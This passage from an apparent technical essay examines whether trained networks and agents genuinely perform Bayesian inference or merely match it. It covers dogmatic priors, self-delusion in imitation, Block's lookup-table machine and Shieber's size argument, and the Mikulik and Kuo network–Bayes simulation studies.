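Fudenberg and Kamada note that when players move once, simultaneously, and see the outcome each time, play that settles down can be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium. In games with several stages, play need not reveal what people would do at positions never reached, so false beliefs may persist. It is hard to say exactly when such beliefs are harmless. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that, under certain conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved the claim with a counterexample and proved an alternative.

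Governments can be in Ann's position too. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace the Lucas critique to a false belief about off-path play. (The critique, by the economist Robert Lucas, is that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another.)

### Priors that stop an agent from testing its beliefs

An agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still never gather the evidence that would correct its prior. In the original bandit, suppose B starts paying 0.9 after training. An agent whose prior allows only 0.2 or 0.4 for B continues to pull A and earns 6 points instead of 9. Because it never pulls B, it sees no evidence against its prior, however many episodes it plays.

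Adding the true value of B to the prior would not always help. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior gives some probability to every computable environment. They show that a prior of this kind, which they call the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

In the bandit, suppose A yields an average of 0.3 points per pull, B yields 0.9, and the agent has a long future. Its prior gives probability 1/11 to an ordinary machine and 10/11 to a trap, which behaves the same way until the agent pulls B and then yields nothing ever again. Even if the ordinary machine's B yielded a point every time, pulling B would be worth at most 1/11 of a point per pull, or about 0.09. Always pulling A is worth 0.3, so the agent never tries B. After a million pulls of A, the trap still has probability 10/11, because A's results are equally likely on both machines.

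By the general theorem, for any computable policy and any ε above zero, there is a prior that makes the policy's action the only optimal one at every history it produces where its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds ε. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the Bayesian mixture. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent has a finite lifetime, such a prior exists for any policy at all. The claim that a system is Bayes-optimal for some prior therefore does not rule out any behaviour in the histories it produces.

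A bad prior harms a pure predictor much less than an acting agent, whose bias can last forever. Leike and Hutter recall that when a predictor of the same universal kind faces a deterministic computable sequence, changing the reference computer that defines its prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The sequence continues regardless of the predictions, so the predictor keeps receiving evidence.

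These results have limits. Leike and Hutter regard the reference computers behind their bad priors as unnatural, and the threat of a later trap does not deter an agent that maximizes only its next reward. AIXI also learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, though it may never learn the value of the actions it avoids. Extra exploration can help. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, but it has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

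### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Prediction and action also differ in what an action reveals. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, imitates an expert by choosing the actions it predicts.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An observer who doesn't know can learn the location by watching, so after the expert opens box 1, the observer should predict a prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it gives each box probability 1/2 and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still 1/2.

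The correction is to leave out the evidence that the action would have carried had the expert chosen it. With θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for what the box contains, the two posteriors are

after the expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

after the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose without access to θ, which statisticians call an intervention. When the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula correctly gives box 2 probability 1. The first gives both boxes probability 0, because an expert never finds a frog. So half of the imitator's episodes lead to a history that cannot occur in its training data.

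Ortega and colleagues also try a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, its probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08, but it rises to 0.33 if the model treats its own pull as the expert's. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six, and the failure divides them by only three, so even a run of losses on arm 3 makes the model more confident that arm 3 is best.

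In the three published 20-round runs of this kind of model, it finds the best arm once. In another run it pulls arm 3 in 19 rounds and collects five rewards, and in the third it spends most of its pulls on a different inferior arm. In three runs with the corrected posterior, the model tries more arms at first and then favours the best one. These runs only illustrate the pattern, which the arithmetic already explains.

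To train a network to make the correct update, Ortega and colleagues let it choose an action and then ask which action the expert would have taken at that point. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the network's action. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, even in unlimited numbers, because they don't show what the same expert, with the same hidden information, would do after a different action. An incorrect update does little harm when observations quickly reveal the task. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because its models treat actions as inputs, not random events to explain.

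### What exploration adds, and when it fades

If the agent sometimes acts at random during training, it encounters and is scored on histories that its final policy avoids. In Ortega and colleagues' 2019 scheme, the network estimates the value q of each action and chooses with probability proportional to exp(βq). β starts at 0, which makes every action equally likely, and is raised until the policy is nearly deterministic.

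For a single pull in the original bandit, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.3 before any evidence about B. The agent pulls B half the time at β = 0, 4.7% of the time at β = 10, and about once in 3.3 million pulls at β = 50. Selten's argument holds for any positive probability of a mistake, but training requires actual samples. At β = 50, a million first pulls would most likely not include a single pull of B.

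Early exploration is enough to expose the policy that stays on B, because that policy now loses points whenever a random pull lands on B. But exploration alone doesn't produce an agent that tracks B, because "always A" is still the best response at every explored history. Training only the choices therefore gives the agent no incentive to distinguish wins on B from losses.

By contrast, a network that learns action values must correctly estimate the value of a last pull of B as 0.333 after an earlier win on B and 0.286 after an earlier loss, even though it should choose A in both cases. It would need these estimates to choose correctly if A later fell to 0.3. But the 2019 scheme computes the loss only from the value of the action taken, so these estimates affect the loss only in episodes that include B twice. With two pulls per episode, this happens in a quarter of episodes at β = 0, about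 one in 435 at β = 10, and fewer than one in a trillion at β = 50.

Once exploration stops, the agent gets no more samples that could correct its estimates for these histories. A lookup table would keep the estimates as they were after the last samples, but in a network, later updates for other histories can change them without producing any training error. How much of the early learning survives therefore depends on the schedule for β, how long training continues after exploration stops, and how the network shares weights between histories.

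Another option is to train the predictor on actions that don't depend on the policy. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider a network that learns to predict what happens after uniformly random actions. They freeze this predictor before training a second network to explore, so the explorer's changing policy can't remove histories from the predictor's training. Their theory assumes the predictor has enough capacity and data to match the Bayesian posterior predictive.

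In the ten-pull bandit, random choice gives every sequence of arms the same probability, 1/1,024, so pulls of B are common throughout. But in an environment with two actions, where some observation appears only after 30 correct choices in a row, an agent choosing at random would reach that observation about once in a billion attempts.

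## Lookup tables that behave like Bayesian agents

An agent that gives the Bayesian response after every possible history, including those its own policy avoids, might still be looking up its responses in a table. Philosophers of mind have used the same possibility to argue that correct behaviour, however extensive, doesn't prove intelligence.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) uses the argument against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first strengthens the view he wants to refute. Because judges can be prejudiced or gullible, he drops the judge and supposes that someone can define a "sensible" reply. In the revised view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, even if the system doesn't show it. A paralysed person still has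 this capacity, as does someone who pretends to be stupid.

He then describes a machine with this capacity:

1. In an hour, a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Programmers list every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence.
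4. The judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but it only searches a list. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces them also matters. He claims only that at least one way of producing replies is not intelligent, so he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently.

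In a second version of the machine, the programmers store one reply for each possible conversation so far, which makes it a lookup policy. Block extends the argument to robots. If a robot's eyes produce pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each.

A complete table for the 20-flip coin game is a small machine of this kind. It agrees with the rule of succession at every history but never combines evidence with a prior during play, so agreement at every possible history doesn't show that an agent is doing inference. Transfer tests don't solve this problem in principle. If the experimenter announces a new prior in a message of limited length, there are finitely many messages, so a larger table can hold a response to every combination of message and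 history.

Block's conclusion about intelligence doesn't apply straightforwardly to inference, though. He says the machine is unintelligent because its processing is very elementary and lacks a "richness" that he admits he can't define. The counting agent is almost as elementary, with two counters and a division, but its counts determine the whole posterior. If it performs inference and the table does not, the reason is probably not richness but, more plausibly, that the counting agent applies one rule to many histories.

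### The table's maker and the reader's intuition

Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A defender of behavioural tests could accept this and reply that the conversation was still good evidence of thinking that the programmers had done earlier.

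The reply works for a table that people wrote. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, and in that case nobody would have done the thinking.

Training can also fill a table by tallying how often each history continues with heads, without a programmer or a program ever computing a posterior. The entries are right because of how the training coins landed, not by accident. Anyone who says that the maker of this table did the inference has to count the tallying as inference.

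Other critics distrust the intuition that the machine is stupid, because a list with more entries than the universe has particles is much harder to picture than a filing cabinet. Block concedes that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate. He had once argued that a robot would lack a mind if an army of people controlled it, each doing one small step. The philosopher William Lycan answered that a brain would look just as mindless to a molecule-sized observer inside it. Block accepts that this changes the intuition, and says that one should look for an intuition's source before relying on it. He traces the intuition about the list-searching machine to the machine's simple processing.

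The opposite intuition is also strong. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) compares intelligence to fluency in Italian. If Pietro has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency. Block's opponents think of intelligence this way, while his supporters think of it more like an illness, where someone can have all the symptoms without the underlying cause. Our judgement of the coin table depends less on such intuitions, since we know exactly what the table does. Whether we should say that it has beliefs about the coin depends on what we mean by belief.

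### The argument from size

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the objection in 1956, a quarter of a century before Block. As Shieber notes, they wrote that one could "in principle" design a machine with a complete set of stored responses to all possible stimuli. In practice, the machine would need too many responses. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 strings.

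He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to give sensible replies, one conceivable exception refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. He adds that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole list could fit inside a head.

Shieber grants the logical point but defends a slightly weaker claim, which allows a tiny probability of error and assumes that the machine has to fit in the universe. He first considers a judge who picks k test conversations at random from all possible ones, and a machine that replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of so good a result would be at most about e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

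A machine that stores only the answers to the questions it happens to get needs space proportional to the length of the test, but storing answers for half of all possible tests takes space that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that English carries about one bit per character, or 670 bits in 140 words, which a person can say in under a minute. There are more strings of 670 bits than the 10^200 bits he generously allows for the storage capacity of the universe. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, about 800 words would be enough to exceed its capacity. The physical limits he cites apply even if matter is infinitely divisible.

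Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time signals need to cross the machine. A table the size of the universe couldn't return its answers before the test was over. This delay reduces the longest test any table could pass to about 27 seconds, or 18 with a tighter physical limit on storage. A table one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could pass a test of up to 5.6 seconds.

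A system that can converse sensibly for an hour on any topic is therefore not a complete table. It has to compress, using the same parts of its mechanism for many different conversations. The argument doesn't show what that mechanism is, or prove that a short computer program could hold such conversations. People's ability to hold them is the best evidence that something compact can.

It is also unclear whether compression is enough for intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Block that the definition should require a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this would set a condition on the system's internal workings, so the definition would no longer judge by behaviour alone. He also asked whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Human minds might not avoid it altogether, and some smaller version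 of his machine might postpone it for long enough.

Block's other example is a computer that tracks every particle in a person's body to work out what that person would type. It could do this for years without needing an ever-larger table, yet Block doubts that it would be intelligent. He expressed similar doubts about machines that simulate a person's nervous system or psychology, but Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said these doubts went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument might defeat the Turing test.

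### Short and long episodes

The argument from size fails for short coin games. At four bytes per entry, the table for 20 flips has about a million entries and takes up 4 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. The table for 40 flips takes up 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a large hard drive. The table for 100 flips, stored at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would fill a cube 34 kilometres on each side. The table for 400 flips would have more than 10^120 entries, which exceeds Shieber's tighter limit on the number of bits in the universe. The counting agent needs only 80,200 states for the same game.

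An agent that acts needs a much smaller table if it stores only the histories its policy can reach. In a two-armed bandit with ten pulls, each pull has four possible results, because either arm can win or lose, so a complete table has 349,525 entries. Under a deterministic policy, the history determines which arm the agent pulls next. Only the wins and losses vary, so the agent can reach just 1,023 histories, and a table of those is enough for perfect play in training. The smaller table has no entry for what to do after the agent is forced to pull the other arm.

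In these small games, perfect behaviour doesn't show that a system compresses. A programmer could generate the complete table with a few lines of code, and many networks have at least as many weights as the 20-flip table has numbers. How the system acquired its responses is more informative. If a trained network responds correctly after histories that weren't in its training data, it can't have stored its answers one history at a time.

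A longer episode can also reveal that an agent is a lookup table, because the table's entries run out. Block argues that such a limit doesn't rule out a genuine capacity, since people also die and have finite memories. We can say that a person without those limits could go on indefinitely, but that is already a claim about mechanisms. Similarly, the counting agent can continue past flip 20 only if its counters have room, and saying that it would follow the rule of succession forever with larger counters describes how it works inside.

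### What held-out episodes can detect

Machine learning researchers usually check for memorization by testing on held-out episodes, which come from the same task distribution as the training episodes but are not used in training. How well this works depends on the kind of table or rule the system uses.

A complete lookup table passes any test on held-out episodes of the permitted length, because it has the right entry for every one. Only its size, longer episodes or an examination of its internals could distinguish it from a Bayesian agent.

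A lookup table built only from training episodes has no entry for histories that never occurred in training, and new episodes can contain such histories. Suppose the table stores the correct prediction for every history in 100,000 training episodes and predicts 1/2 after any other. This assumption is generous, because a history that occurred only once would have a tally of 0 or 1. If the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, the lookup table would give these results on the last flip of a held-out episode:

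| Flips per episode | New episodes whose last-flip history is in the table | Average loss above the reference agent's, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 0.03 |
| 40 | 16% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.23 |

Always answering 1/2 gives a loss about 0.25 bits higher than the reference agent's on the 20th flip and 0.27 bits higher on the 100th. The table for 20-flip episodes keeps nearly nine tenths of this advantage on the 20th flip, even though it lacks about 90% of the possible histories. Strongly biased coins repeatedly produce the same few sequences, and half of all episodes reach one of just 10,072 of the 524,288 possible histories. The missing histories mostly have similar numbers of heads and tails, so answering 1/2 for them is not far wrong.

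Held-out episodes therefore reveal this kind of table clearly only when they are long or varied enough that few of their histories appeared in training. In short games, an experimenter should remove the histories that appeared in training and compare predictions only on the rest.

A compressed rule that is right only on the training tasks is much harder to detect. In the bandit, for example, "Always A" plays perfectly in every held-out episode until someone changes the number on machine A. A prediction rule can fail in the same way. For example, the training coins might land heads with probability 0.25 or 0.75, in episodes of 101 flips. The reference agent tracks the lead of heads over tails throughout. Another predictor uses the same formula but stops counting after 50 flips and bases all later predictions on the lead at that point.

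With the training coins, the more likely side is ahead after 50 flips in all but about one episode in 8,200. Stopping early therefore adds only about 0.002 bits to a total loss of about 83 bits per episode. A test with 1,000 held-out episodes would have an almost 90% chance of including none of these exceptions, and even a much larger test would show only a tiny difference in average loss.

Shieber describes a similar problem with "cooked" demonstrations, in which a judge asks only the kinds of question that a program can handle. The transcript looks convincing but provides no evidence of how the program would handle other questions. His sampling argument has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only the set from which the judge draws the tests. Held-out episodes come from the training distribution, so they can show with great confidence that a rule works on that distribution, but not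 whether it works on other coins.

Testing on a fair coin would distinguish the predictor that stops counting from the reference agent. In about one episode in six, the side that leads after 100 fair flips is the one that was behind after 50. In those episodes, the reference agent has switched to favouring the other training coin, while the predictor that stops counting still favours the original one.

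## Trained networks compared with Bayes-optimal agents on their training tasks

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 small tasks, looking first at their outputs and then at their internal states. They wanted to test the theory that fully optimal training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour, and to find out how trained networks work, since a network could match a Bayes-optimal agent by counting, by looking up stored answers or in some less orderly way.

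### The tasks and the networks

Each task had to be simple enough that a programmer could write the Bayes-optimal agent for it. In ten of the 14 tasks, the network predicted the next observation: a coin flip (with three different priors, one of them uniform), a draw with three possible outcomes (three priors), or a number from an exponential distribution (two priors) or a normal distribution (two priors). The other four were two-armed bandits. In two of these, a lever gave either one point or nothing, and in the other two it gave a normally distributed reward. Every episode lasted 20 steps and began with new parameters drawn from the task's prior.

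The networks had three layers of equal width, the middle one an LSTM that served as memory. The prediction networks were 32 units wide with a memory state of 64 numbers, and the bandit networks were 256 units wide with a memory state of 512 numbers. These networks were far larger than the tasks require. Mikulik and colleagues note that a width of 3 would be enough for the prediction tasks in principle, but the smallest networks learned slowly and erratically. For each task they trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They trained the prediction networks on log loss and the bandit networks on total reward, with each pull counting 5% less than the one before. They then tested every network on 500 episodes.

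### How closely the outputs matched

For the prediction tasks, both agents received the same observations. At each step, Mikulik and colleagues took the KL divergence between the reference agent's prediction and the network's, and they added up the 20 values and averaged the sum over episodes:

d = average over episodes of Σ KL( reference agent's prediction ‖ network's prediction ).

This is the excess loss, estimated from a sample of episodes.

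Bandits can have several optimal policies, so the measure for those tasks was the absolute difference between the network's average reward and the reference agent's. A network can choose different arms from the reference agent on many pulls and still have a difference of zero if its average reward is the same.

In the coin game with a uniform prior, the median d over the ten networks fell from 3.178 nats per episode before training to 0.006 after it. A predictor that always output 1/2 would get 2.7, slightly better than the untrained networks. After training, the median d was 0.001 to 0.007 on the other coin tasks and the three-outcome tasks, 0.014 and 0.030 on the normal tasks, and 0.005 and 0.066 on the exponential tasks.

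The bandit networks ended within 0.002 to 0.010 points of the reference agent, compared with 0.083 to 0.415 before training. These figures appear to be per-pull averages, because choosing at random in the first bandit would lose about two points over a whole episode. The ten runs behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

Even a d as small as 0.006 doesn't rule out memorized answers. The axes of the published training curves suggest that each prediction network saw about ten million observations, or 500,000 episodes. A lookup table could store the correct prediction for every history in that many training episodes and predict 1/2 for every other history. It would lack about 64% of the possible histories before the last flip, but its d on new episodes would be only about 0.010 nats.

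Mikulik and colleagues let networks trained on 20-step episodes continue to step 30, and their plots show the networks staying close to the reference agent. These longer episodes are better evidence that the networks had learned something general, because the last predictions follow histories too long to have occurred in training, although the tasks are the same.

### Translating one agent's states into the other's

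For the internal comparison, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether each agent simulates the other, which requires a map φ between their states that preserves transitions and outputs. They couldn't check every state of a network's memory, so they used an approximate version:

1. Give both agents the same sequences of inputs and record their states at every step.
2. Reduce the network's state to its main directions of variation (its principal components), keeping as many numbers as there are in the reference agent's sufficient statistic.
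3. Use 500 episodes to train another small network, which plays the part of φ, to turn one agent's state into the other's state at the same step.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure the state error, which is the mean squared distance between the translated states and the real ones.
5. Put each translated state into the receiving agent and measure the output error, which is the difference between its output and the original agent's.

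The comparison runs in both directions. In the forward direction, φ translates the network's states for the reference agent, which tests whether the reference agent simulates the network. In the reverse direction, φ translates the reference agent's states for the network.

The table gives median output differences for six of the tasks, in nats per prediction or points per pull. The published output errors for the prediction tasks appear to be averages per step, so the first two columns of figures show episode sums divided by 20 to match.

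| Task | Untrained network against reference agent | Trained network against reference agent | Forward output error after training | Reverse output error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.159 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin, prior favouring tails | 0.304 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
| Three outcomes, uniform prior | 0.188 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| Normal numbers with little noise | 1.265 | 0.0015 | 0.013 | 0.746 |
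| Bandit, uniform priors | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Bandit, normal rewards, wide prior | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.430 |

When the trained network's memory was translated into the Bayes-optimal agent's states, the agent gave nearly the same outputs as the network. In the reverse direction, the error on the uniform coin task was about 100 times the trained network's own. In three of the four bandit tasks, a trained network acting from translated states did about as badly as an untrained one. In the fourth, the difference was only 0.008 points. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-optimal agent simulates the trained networks very well, but that the networks don't always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent accurately.

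### Why a lookup table would pass in one direction

Under this definition, a complete lookup table would also pass in the forward direction, a consequence that Mikulik and colleagues do not state. In the coin game, let φ map each history to its counts of heads and tails. After one more flip, φ maps the table's new history to the counting agent's new counts, and the table's entry for that history is the prediction that the counting agent computes from those counts. Low errors in this direction therefore can't distinguish a trained network from a table.

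The table fails in the reverse direction, because the counts (1, 1) would have to map to both heads-tails and tails-heads. Comparing outputs wouldn't reveal this failure. If the map picks heads-tails for (1, 1), the table's entry is still the correct 1/2, and the same is true for every other pair of counts, since all histories with the same counts have the same entry. An experimenter can therefore detect the table only by comparing states in the reverse direction.

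### Two explanations for the failed direction

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks fail in the reverse direction because, like the table, they represent equivalent histories differently, so their sufficient statistic isn't minimal.

The reported figures only partly fit this explanation. A table fails the state comparison but can still give the right outputs, whereas the trained prediction networks failed on their outputs. The networks' reverse state errors were at most 0.040, on a scale where always guessing the average state would give about 1, and they were lower than the forward state errors in every prediction task.

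The method may have caused some of the output error. In the prediction tasks, φ had to match only two or three components of a 64-number memory. To run the network from a translated state, Mikulik and colleagues set the other components to their averages over the test episodes. Those other components accounted for 6% of the memory's variation in the uniform coin game and 12% in one of the normal tasks. If the network's predictions depend on them, it will predict badly from a translated state even if it has merged every pair of histories with the same counts. The output errors alone therefore don't show that the networks kept such histories apart.

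The forward state errors have a different problem, which is that they were already low before training. In the bandit with uniform priors, the forward state error was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after it, and in another bandit it rose from 0.028 to 0.040. Mikulik and colleagues attribute the low starting values to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to have a different internal state for each history, so its state preserves all the inputs even though the network has learned nothing about the task. The fitted map can then recover the wins and losses from that state.

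In the coin game with a uniform prior, by contrast, training reduced the forward state error from 0.343 to 0.031, so it made the counts easier to recover. The untrained networks also have large forward output errors in most tasks because their outputs are wrong. But a system that records its whole history and gives the right outputs would pass both parts of the forward test, whether or not it keeps counts.

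### What the reviewers questioned

The study by Mikulik and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. All four reviewers ended up in favour of accepting it, but several of their objections concern what can be concluded from the match between the trained networks and Bayes-optimal agents.

One reviewer asked why anyone would expect the networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems. The reviewer called the study mostly confirmatory and wanted alternative hypotheses, with experiments to distinguish between them. One alternative is a complete lookup table, which neither the output comparison nor the forward simulation rules out.

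The same reviewer noted that the networks were evaluated only on their training tasks. The failures in the reverse direction might mean that the networks had picked up spurious correlations, and the reviewer guessed that these hidden differences could change behaviour on new tasks. Running the networks to 30 steps doesn't test this, because the coins and levers still come from the training prior.

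Another reviewer was not convinced by the simulation results because the fitted map was a network with three hidden layers, which could be doing much of the computation. Testing the map on new episodes shows that it didn't simply memorize its training data. The test doesn't show whether the map is doing the counting, since a map that receives a complete record of the flips can count them itself.

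This reviewer suggested repeating the analysis on an agent that sees only the last few observations. The published appendix includes such agents and reports that short windows greatly reduced their scores. In some tasks, agents with a window as long as the episode scored almost as well as the LSTM, while in others the scores levelled off below the LSTM's. The appendix gives only the scores of these agents, with no state comparison.

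In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues let the trained network choose the levers and fed its actions and rewards to the reference agent, so that both agents had the same experience. A reviewer asked how this affected the validity of the results. The state comparison covers only histories that the network's own policy produces, so if the network would respond badly after a pull it never makes, neither this comparison nor the reward comparison could detect it. Mikulik and colleagues list the difficulty of covering enough possible experiences as the main obstacle to using their method on more complex agents.

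The reviewers also doubted that the results would carry over to harder problems. One called the number of training runs needed to fit such simple functions "eye-watering" and pointed out that in chess or Go, finding the best move takes a hard calculation even with a perfect summary of the position. The meta-reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper also questioned the significance of tasks that have an analytical solution. In the proceedings abstract, Mikulik and colleagues suggest that meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, but in another version they suggest only that it "might serve as" one.

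### Training networks to predict as well as act

A different training objective might lead a network to merge equivalent histories when reward doesn't favour merging them. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of network on tasks that require actions. Both had a recurrent layer of 256 units that fed a narrow bottleneck layer, and the rest of the network used the bottleneck's output to select an action.

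The conventional network was trained entirely on reward. In the other network, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chose actions was trained on reward. The predictive loss also penalised large changes in the bottleneck's summary from one step to the next.

The tasks included a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls, bandits whose reward probabilities changed during the episode, and a cart that had to find a hidden goal. In the Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it finds the treasure. It can also give up one point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is correct only 70% or 80% of the time. In a harder version, the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at every step.

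In the oracle bandit, one of ten levers pays 5 points and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh lever pays one tenth of the 5-point lever's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that lever 3 pays 5 points. The agent has six pulls, and the best policy is to pull the eleventh lever first and then use the remaining five pulls on the 5-point lever.

Kuo and colleagues repeated the simulation analysis in both directions, using input sequences from the Bayes-optimal agent's play instead of the network's. The comparison then covers different histories, but still leaves out those an optimal agent avoids. The table shows mean state errors in the reverse direction.

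| Task | Bottleneck, conventional | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent layer, conventional | Recurrent layer, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 0.366 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| Hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

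In the two-armed bandit, both kinds of network earned close to the optimal reward, but the conventional network's bottleneck had more than six times the state error of the predictively trained network's. Networks that behaved near-optimally in training could therefore still represent the evidence differently in their bottlenecks. The advantage of predictive training was less consistent in the forward direction. In one of the changing bandits, the conventional network had the lower forward error (0.003 compared with 0.009). This is roughly what we would expect from the lookup-table argument, since a network can do well in the forward direction without merging any histories.

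Both networks had bottlenecks of the same size, so bottleneck size doesn't explain the difference. Kuo and colleagues also found that removing the penalty on large changes made the match worse in most tasks, while also training the recurrent layer on reward brought no consistent improvement. They attribute most of the benefit to prediction. To predict the next reward, the network has to keep evidence that it may not need for its next choice. But it is trained to predict rewards only for the actions its own policy takes, so levers it has stopped pulling no longer contribute to the predictive loss.

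The recurrent layer complicates the claim that predictive training produces Bayes-optimal states. In the two-armed bandit, the predictive network's recurrent layer was further from the reference agent than the conventional network's. This layer holds the network's memory, and the bottleneck affects it only through the actions the network takes. The network therefore computes its next bottleneck state from a memory that may still represent equivalent histories differently. The bottleneck resembles a Bayesian belief as a summary of what the agent has seen, but the recurrent process that updates it may not be equivalent to the reference agent.

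### The follow-up's tests on changed tasks

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether networks with better internal states performed better on new tasks, much as the NeurIPS reviewer had guessed. They trained both kinds of network on the moving tiger at 70% accuracy, then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive network averaged −15.9 points, close to the optimum for the new task, and the conventional network averaged −25.6.

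However, the moving tiger at 70% accuracy was the only Tiger task on which the conventional network fell short of the optimal return in training. Its policy was already worse than the other network's at that point, which may explain some or all of the later gap.

The score also doesn't show how either network used the more reliable evidence. Each sound multiplies the odds on the tiger's location by 7/3 at 70% accuracy and by 4 at 80%. The reference agent for the training task would keep using 7/3, because its prior doesn't allow for any other accuracy. To check whether the network does the same, one would have to count the matching sounds it waits for before it opens a door.

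In their other test, Kuo and colleagues first trained the networks on oracle bandits in which the good lever was always one of the first five, then continued training with the good lever among the other five. The predictive network learned the new version much faster. This test measures how quickly a network relearns, and there was no immediate Bayesian response to compare it with. Every task in the first round of training rules out a payout of 0.8 from the eleventh lever, so the reference agent's posterior after seeing one is undefined.

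The two-armed bandit would have allowed a fairer comparison, because both networks earned nearly the optimal reward on it with different bottlenecks, but Kuo and colleagues report no transfer test for that task.

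## Transfer tests for Bayesian inference in human perception

Psychologists who study perception and movement, like machine learning researchers who study networks, have difficulty telling whether near-optimal behaviour comes from Bayesian inference. In many experiments, people combine what they see with what they have learned about the task almost as well as a Bayesian observer would. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that such performance is necessary if perception is Bayesian inference, but is only weak evidence for Bayesian inference. For example, they described a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory.

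*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) summarises the problem in terms of a reinforcement learner that builds a separate look-up table for each combination of prior and evidence. The game that participants played in *Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a learner could succeed. Someone throws a coin into a pond, and five splashes appear around the place where it sank. The player moves a net left or right to catch the coin, then sees where it was. The coins cluster around the middle of the screen, so the best guess lies between the middle and the centre of the splashes.

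A rote learner could reach this guess without computing a posterior. For each pattern of splashes, it would store a position for the net and shift it slightly towards the coin after every trial with that pattern. The stored position would settle on the average position of the coins that had produced the pattern.

### Changing the noise

Suppose the coins and the splashes both follow normal distributions. The best guess is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the centre of the splashes, and the weight on the splashes is

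prior variance / (prior variance + evidence variance).

With five splashes, the evidence variance is the variance of a single splash divided by five.

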